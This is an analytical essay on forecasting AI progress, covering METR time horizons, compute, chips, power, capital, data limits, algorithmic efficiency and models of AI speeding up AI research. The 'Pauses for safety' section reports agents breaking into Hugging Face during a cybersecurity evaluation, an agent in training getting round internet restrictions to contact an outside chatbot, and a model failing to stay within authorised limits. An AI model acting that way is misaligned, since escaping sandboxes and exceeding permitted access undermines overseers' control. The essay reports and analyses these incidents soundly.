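| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 160 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 570 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 3,500 hours |

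The forecast for two years later is either a month of full-time work or nearly two years of it, depending on the start date. Developers changed their methods in 2024, which is a good reason to prefer the recent rate. But a short series contains few record-setting models, and a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing where the line steepens will tend to overestimate the trend. Fithian's reanalysis gives another reason for caution with the middle row. Horizons grew from a few minutes to an hour during that period, and much of that growth was in the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI.

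In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. At a doubling time of 89 days, growth offsets a 20% reduction in about a month, so the correction matters far less than the trend's start date.

The shortage of long tasks was a bigger problem. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and a slight change in the slope of the curve can move that estimate by many hours. METR therefore gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours" rather than a precise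 value.

Some shorter ranges had few tasks too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six two-to-four-hour tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most came from cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all six. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training it on such contests for safety reasons. A developer who did train on them could raise its model's horizon without making the model better at other long tasks.

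Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements in November 2026. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week. These figures are second-hand but consistent with the older series. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September implies a doubling time of about four months.

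Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to the difficulty of scoring such work for reinforcement learning.

The length of task that models can complete dependably has also grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. The two values come from different versions of the suite, but the 80% horizon grew nearly fivefold while the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold. The ratio between the two horizons rose from four to ten, whereas a constant failure rate would have kept it at about three.

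### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Work inside a company often lacks the complete instructions and agreed marking of a benchmark task. In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that real AI research is much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest, as part of a larger case against runaway self-improvement. His November article estimated the gap. He converted the ECI score of the best model on 1 September into a METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the 80% horizon he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one he derived from Google's internal data in the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The internal horizons would therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

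The figure of 26.7 hours was converted from an ECI score rather than measured, and it looks too high. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a tenth of that, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also gives ratios based on the ECI scores of the companies' own models instead of the overall leader's, which is the fairer comparison. These ratios are much smaller, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, but the gap is still large.

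*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI measures its internal work. An AI agent examines researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the task succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports how often agents succeeded without human help, and the first two rows below give those rates. For the other two rows, I place the task groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) and draw a curve of the type METR uses through the two points.

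| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far from both points. Still, the October estimate for the 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and the table suggests why he found such slow growth. The horizon barely moved at 80% success but doubled about every five months at 50%, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The same internal data can therefore show near-stagnation or rapid progress, depending on the success rate.

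METR's horizons are also less certain at 80% success. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. In that analysis, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task or the average over all tasks. At 50% success, METR's 40-hour horizon is about 18 times the implied 2 hours 13 minutes. The choice of threshold therefore explains much of the disagreement about how fast horizons grow, but little of the difference in their length.

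Human help accounts for some of that difference. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November rates count such tasks as failures, even if a researcher only corrected one misunderstanding. If the same proportion held in October, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would be above 70% counting those completed with help, compared with 35% without it. METR's agents get no help either, but their instructions are complete from the start, so there is less for a person to clarify.

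The hours may also not be equivalent, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own researchers work on code they know, a task it estimates at two hours could take METR's testers much longer, and the true gap would be smaller.

Changes in the kind of work researchers delegate make the internal trend harder to interpret. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing software for running models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If a company shifted from an equal mix of the two to three-quarters monitoring, its overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is realistic, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown most. Infobae's *OpenAI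 reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also relays the company's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

Naam's article discusses three objections: the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible. The first objection is valid for the 26.7-hour figure. The second is a reason to prefer the ratios of 33 and 41, which don't depend on Anthropic's models.

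Impossible tasks could matter a lot at high success rates. METR can estimate a task's length from how long people took to complete it, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or find an effect that isn't in the data. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. The 50% horizon is affected much less, which is another reason to use it for comparing companies with benchmarks.

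OpenAI or Google could remove much of the uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of finished internal tasks, recording how long each took a researcher, and running every new model on the sample several times without help. This would hold the mix of work constant and exclude impossible requests. The repeated runs would also show whether agents fail at random or always on the same tasks.

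## What happens if compute, data or money grow more slowly

Progress can slow down even if every scaling law continues to hold. On the invented benchmark, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the score rises 7 points a year if compute grows fivefold annually, 3 points if it doubles, and not at all if it stays constant. Someone who sees only the yearly scores can't tell whether compute has become less effective or has grown more slowly. Outsiders can measure the growth of most inputs better than the returns to them, because chip sales, building sites and company accounts leave public traces.

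### Training compute

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). The largest training run Epoch lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Some of this growth came from a source that is running out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth at 4.8-fold a year, attributes about a third of it to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Removing a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, leaves about 2.8-fold a year. (The article also says that runs lengthened 1.4 times a year, which would leave 3.4-fold.)

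In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed why training runs should stop getting longer. A developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms, and one who trains for too long has less time to turn the model into a product. Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow within about two years, to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, and thought the slowdown might take another year to show up in released models. Both still expected a run of 10^29 operations by 2030. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025, threefold annual growth would just reach that figure by 2030, while fivefold growth would reach 1.6 × 10^30.

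Developers could keep up the old pace for a while by using a larger share of their compute for final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that these runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Raising the share for final runs to 50% would cover the difference between threefold and fivefold annual growth for about three years. But it would nearly halve the share left for experiments, which developers need to find better algorithms.

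### Chips and memory

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate, so extending the 3.3-fold trend indefinitely would overestimate capacity.

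Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the main constraints on chip production in 2025 were memory and packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), not the manufacture of the processors themselves. In an older projection, Epoch AI estimated that there would be enough chips in 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grows threefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run in 2030 will be well below the central estimate, while fivefold growth a year would exceed it.

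Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If the three companies' combined compute grew fourfold a year and the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years. Using each chip more efficiently also helps. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

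### Power and building sites

Epoch AI reports in *AI data centers* that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year). It also reports that the centre's computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year), because newer chips do more work per watt.

Construction plans point to slower growth. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2026, the largest site's computing power rises from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach that size. At that rate, it doubles about every ten months. The seven-month trend would give about 5 million by then. Developers may still announce larger sites or miss their deadlines.

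Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so the capacity of a single site doesn't limit the run's size. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Speeding up the construction of new power stations is harder. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a September 2025 Epoch AI article by Edelman and Anson Ho, notes that the largest US plants have taken two to six years to build. At that pace, a plant begun at the end of 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2032.

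### Capital

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. Three more doublings would take it to 11%, so spending can't keep doubling for long unless AI makes the economy much larger. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on reserves, borrow or raise money from investors.

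The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. It estimates that meeting a projected demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, would cost nearly $7 trillion. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Both could be right, because one fast-growing company can find money for the next few data centres even if the whole industry can't finance its plans for 2030.

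Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still finance their spending largely through external investment. Revenue could replace some of that money, but if investors became less willing to provide it, compute growth could slow even if additional compute still improved AI as much as before.

### When human-written text runs out

The date depends on how much text a model needs. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations would use about 115 trillion tokens. But many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that these may need far more text. It suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter could be best for a model that uses one parameter in 32, like DeepSeek-V3. The same run would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages,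 held about 240 trillion before 2023, including text that developers would normally filter out.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The post cites a 2023 experiment in which up to about five repetitions did little harm. Like the post, the table assumes a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026. It also assumes that compute triples each year after that, so the text required grows by a factor of the square root of three, or 73%, a year.

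| Tokens per active parameter | Text needed in 2026 | More than Common Crawl once | More than Common Crawl five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2030 |
| 240 | 400 trillion tokens | by 2026 | 2028 |

With fivefold growth in compute, the dates in the last column come about a year earlier. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, more than Common Crawl, but Epoch AI expects it to grow by only 50% by 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that images, video and audio could triple the supply of data. With threefold growth in compute, tripling the supply delays those dates by two years.

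Running out of text would slow progress gradually. The next table applies the refitted Chinchilla formula, starting with a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter using 4 × 10^27 operations. In one column the amount of text grows with the model, and in the other it stays at 115 trillion tokens.

| Further increase in compute | Fall in loss if text grows | Fall in loss if text is fixed |
|---|---|---|
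| First tenfold | 0.0109 | 0.0097 |
| Second tenfold | 0.0073 | 0.0043 |
| Third tenfold | 0.0048 | 0.0020 |

The first tenfold increase still gives nearly 90% of its normal benefit, but the third gives only 40%. These estimates apply the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, and repeating text would reduce the loss. Still, developers could probably pass the limit without an obvious break in the trend, and the loss would probably grow over several years.

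Synthetic data, which models generate, could replace some human writing in training. A model can write solutions to 100,000 maths problems, a program can discard those with wrong answers, and developers can train the next model on the rest. Training on unchecked output would mostly reproduce the earlier model's knowledge and mistakes. If the checker is imperfect, most of the accepted answers can be wrong on problems that the model rarely solves. Synthetic data is therefore most promising in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Generating it takes compute, so it helps less if chips are also scarce.

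Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who think a shortage of good data could hold back capabilities. They also cite Ho and others (2024), who found that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data needed for the same result. If that continues, developers will need less text than the dates above assume.

### Why better algorithms may not fill the gap

Better algorithms could make up for slower compute growth if algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed for a given result) keeps improving at its past pace. Estimates of that pace vary widely. Most of the figures below come from a survey by Cunningham and colleagues, which cites Ho and others (2024), Whitfill and others (2025), Ho (2026) and Gundlach and others (2025). The sixfold figure comes from the study behind the ECI.

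| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | All of training | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on combined benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10-fold |
| Gundlach and others, 2025 | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and others, 2025 | Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold |

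Estimates for all of training should be higher than those for pretraining, because they include gains from reinforcement learning and other later steps. But the sixfold estimate shows how uncertain these figures can be. Ho and colleagues model capability as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly gain in efficiency is exp(0.297/k), or about sixfold with their average k of 0.168. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k greatly change the estimated gain. Using k from a single family instead of the average gives fivefold and fourfold for the first two LLaMA families, and twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1.

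The same model estimates how much progress would remain if compute grew more slowly. The gains below are on the study's scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart. The last column shows the gains if half of the efficiency gain depends on compute growth and shrinks as that growth slows.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain from compute | Total if efficiency gains continue | Total if half of them depend on compute growth |
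|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If training compute stopped growing but efficiency gains were independent of compute, capability would still grow at about half the old pace. By the study's conversion to METR time horizons, the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to between seven and eight months. If half of the efficiency gains depend on compute growth, capability would grow at only about a quarter of the old pace.

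Efficiency gains probably depend partly on growth in compute. Gundlach and others found faster efficiency gains at frontier scale than in small models, and some improvements save more compute as models grow. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.15 with an old method and as C^−0.17 with a new one, where C is compute, and both perform equally in a small pilot run. At a thousand times the pilot's compute, the old method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the new one for the same loss. At a million times, it needs 6.3 times as much. Measured efficiency at the frontier would improve for years after the new method was discovered, but only because models were getting larger, and the saving would stop growing if compute did.

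The shift from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is an example of this, since using too little text did more harm as models grew. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency might improve faster at larger scales, but they didn't have enough data to test this. The one-half share in the table is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correct share for current models.

Slower compute growth would also leave less compute for experiments. That would make new algorithms harder to find, even if their benefits were the same at every scale.

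### The case for a slowdown

Edelman and Ho expect growth in companies' stocks of compute to slow because each expansion involves slower kinds of construction and so takes longer to build. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once when they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see whether the resulting products make it worthwhile, and then decide on the next.

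| Compute investment | What the developer must wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

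Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The dollar value would then grow about 1.5-fold a year on average, though computing power would grow faster as chips improved. Because the growth rate would keep falling, capability could follow the declining scenario even with log-linear returns.

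The paper still forecasts a slowdown, but gives reasons why the extra lead time may be considerably shorter than its main estimate. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could pay to speed things up. Better ways to predict a model's economic value would let investors commit before they see the results.

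The evidence since then is mixed. The threefold and fourfold growth in spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is faster than the 2.2-fold growth assumed in the forecast. The forecast used Hyperion, which Meta then expected to finish in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now lists the site as reaching its record size at the start of 2028, about three years after work began. But the slower growth in planned record-sized sites fits the forecast, as does the fall in the growth of worldwide additions since 2023.

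Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, which fits his argument that developers have nearly used up the cheap growth in reinforcement learning. The ECI's steady rise through November 2026 doesn't test his forecast, which is about later years. The stronger reply to Ord is that better training recipes and base models can offset some of the rising cost.

80,000 Hours argued more broadly in 2025 that AI progress depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of researchers, and that neither can keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. It expected that by then either AI would be capable enough to accelerate its own development, or progress would probably slow significantly. It also allowed for mixed outcomes, which deserve more weight than a choice between two extremes suggests. In the efficiency table, halving the growth factor from 5 to 2.5 still leaves roughly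 70% to 80% of the yearly gain. The inputs also have different limits, and developers can partly replace one with another, so progress could slow in stages.

The argument also depends on how much AI can speed up research when compute is scarce. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that compute limits would not prevent such an acceleration. If so, AI capabilities could improve faster even while hardware grows more slowly.

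### Pauses for safety

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

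A second pause at OpenAI followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got round internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By early October, OpenAI had restarted the large run from August but had not announced an end to the September pause. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

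A pause in training slows progress, but it is not evidence of weaker returns to compute. On the invented benchmark, a developer who normally gains 7 points a year and stops training for three months gains about 5 that year, although each tenfold increase in compute is still worth 10 points. New chips may keep arriving during the pause, so the developer could catch up afterwards. If a company shelves a release, public scores can flatten while its internal models keep improving.

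A forecaster can distinguish a pause in training from weaker returns to compute by recording when training stopped and restarted, and by comparing models by training compute as well as release date. Returns have weakened only if, with comparable methods and tests, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain after training resumes. If that gain is unchanged, the lost months explain the lower yearly score. Safety measures that add time or cost to every later training run could still slow progress permanently, but without changing what a given amount of compute can achieve.

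## When AI speeds up AI research

Continued improvements in algorithms can partly make up for slower growth in compute. Human researchers used to find all of these improvements themselves, but AI models now write much of the code, run experiments and suggest ideas. A better model can therefore help its developer find improvements for the next one.

Suppose a company uses its best model to find a training method that needs half as much compute. It uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, which is better at finding further improvements. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the next halving takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the models improve faster than the research gets harder.

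People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but some mean any contribution by AI to its own development, while others mean full automation or runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which capabilities improve faster and faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

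### When the loop sustains itself

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. The question is how many more improvements a laboratory makes per year when A is 1% higher and its outside inputs stay the same. Cunningham's team calls this percentage the total elasticity:

total elasticity = a + b × c.

Here a is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second term is the loop through AI, where c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency and b is the percentage gain in new improvements from 1% more capability. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where only the direct effect matters, the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

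If the total elasticity is exactly 1, then 1% more efficiency brings 1% more improvements per year, and efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and above 1 it increases. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of efficiency, so a constant growth rate adds about the same number of points each year. An elasticity of 1 therefore matches the linear scenario, a lower one the declining scenario, and a higher one the exponential scenario. The table shows how many ECI points better algorithms would add each year, starting from a rate at which efficiency triples annually.

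| Year | Total elasticity 0.5 | Total elasticity 1 | Total elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 33.6 |

In the last column, efficiency would become infinite about halfway through the fifth year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each cycle of AI improving AI research takes time. Growth can become infinite only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If every new model takes at least three months to train and test, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. The elasticity may also fall long before efficiency could become infinite.

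### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues base their calibration on how much extra research effort past progress required. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and the inference compute used to run AI researchers. They find from models' ECI scores and training compute that tripling compute adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling efficiency adds the same. Developers therefore had to increase research effort by about 15% for each ECI point they gained from better algorithms.

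If each extra point makes research 15% more productive, the models supply that increase themselves, so algorithms could keep improving at the old pace without more staff or chips. A gain above 15% would make algorithms improve faster.

Each point adds an estimated 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded.

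The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the gain in people's own work, and staff are only one part of research effort, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and the latest points may be worth more than the first.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. This table repeats the calculation with several of the efficiency estimates from the previous section and with two growth rates for research effort.

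| Yearly gain in efficiency | ECI points a year from algorithms | Threshold if research effort triples yearly | Threshold if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.0 | 18% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 15% | 23% |
| 6-fold | 11.6 | 9% | 14% |
| 10-fold | 15.0 | 7% | 11% |

The 9% estimate is already above the threshold if efficiency improves tenfold a year while research effort triples. But the higher efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with the ECI trend. The best ECI score has risen by a little under 20 points a year since mid-2024, and fivefold growth in training compute would account for about 10 of those points. That leaves less than 10 for algorithms, which fits the threefold row best.

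A second method in the paper gives a lower estimate of what a point adds. Older data on trading training compute for inference compute imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. If running AI researchers takes a fifth of the research budget, one point therefore adds between 3% and 6%. For a point to add 15%, the company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI, even at the top of the 15–30% range. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though the team thinks it is still low.

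Cunningham's team nevertheless thinks the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But this growth also suggests that research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, which raises the threshold.

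In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A weak loop still speeds things up

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose each 10-point gain improves research enough to add another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. The total is 20 points, so the loop doubles the pace. More generally, if the loop has a fraction s of the strength it needs to sustain itself, it eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1/(1 − s), as long as outside inputs keep growing as before.

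With the calibration's figures, s is about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%), so the pace would eventually increase about 2.5-fold. Progress would then continue at the higher rate, which is the linear scenario with a kink. If outside inputs stopped growing, progress would slow down, but more gradually than if AI didn't speed up research.

### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is about a later stage, when AI can do every task in AI research. They hold the amount of hardware constant and ask whether progress could keep accelerating through software improvements alone.

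When AI does AI research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Eth and Davidson therefore compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of human researchers grew.

For language models, they cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given result halved every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14). The estimate excludes improvements made after pretraining. Another estimate is that the cost of running models halved every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They use a halving time of 6 months for both, which means efficiency grows fourfold a year. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

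This conflicts less with Cunningham's result than it seems, because the 9% estimate describes researchers using AI assistants, while Eth and Davidson assume that AI has replaced the researchers. A laboratory could be well below the threshold today and cross it as it automates the remaining tasks. But in Cunningham's figures, efficiency and research effort both triple, so the return to research is exactly 1, which is the boundary in Eth and Davidson's test.

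The two papers also count research effort differently. Eth and Davidson measure it by the number of human researchers, but compute for experiments has also been growing. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from that compute, which would not grow in their scenario.

Neither test includes the extra hardware that better AI can pay for. More capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this effect adds to that of better algorithms, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. The revenue channel is slower because finding customers and construction take time. Local opposition can also delay it, and stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

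### Experiments need compute

An automated researcher with a hundred ideas still has to test them. If each test needs a thousand chips for a week, adding researchers mostly lengthens the queue for chips. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing better ones or learning more from each. The next table shows how much research output grows when a laboratory adds AI labour but keeps the same compute. It uses a standard economic formula in which labour and compute start out equally important.

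| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Moderately (1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Easily (2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

In the first row, output can never more than double, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. In the last, it keeps growing strongly.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to find out which row is closest to reality. They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative price of the two changed. A company that can easily replace one with the other should move towards the cheaper one. Assuming that small experiments remain useful as frontier models grow, the data suggest that labour replaces compute easily, but assuming that experiments must grow with the models, it hardly replaces compute at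 all. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

They suggest that a company could settle the matter by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Better algorithms can loosen this limit. Forethought notes that they have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. The previous section described algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale, which would be little help to a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute. But Cunningham's paper raises the possibility that researchers found such algorithms because compute was growing, and that they would look for ones that work at small scale if compute stopped growing.

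### Judgement, spurts and narrow skills

People may still have to do the parts of research that AI does badly. The Decoder, a news site, reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Choosing what to work on may be even harder to hand over to AI, because a laboratory may need months to find out whether a research direction was good.

METR has measured how soon AI agents' progress slows on one well-defined problem, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% of speed-up takes about $2,500 of human labour. Agents find their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levels off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham's paper compares this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take the fruit within reach and then find little more.

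AI may also improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose training takes 100 hours, half of them on calculations that AI can optimise and half on steps that it can't. If AI repeatedly halves the time the calculations take, the total falls to 75 hours, then 62.5, then about 56, which are efficiency gains of 33%, 20% and 11%. Efficiency can't more than double until AI improves the other half, though a forecaster who saw only the first gain might expect rapid acceleration. The paper calls this pattern a growth spurt. Gains are also capped when a process is already close to a physical limit. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

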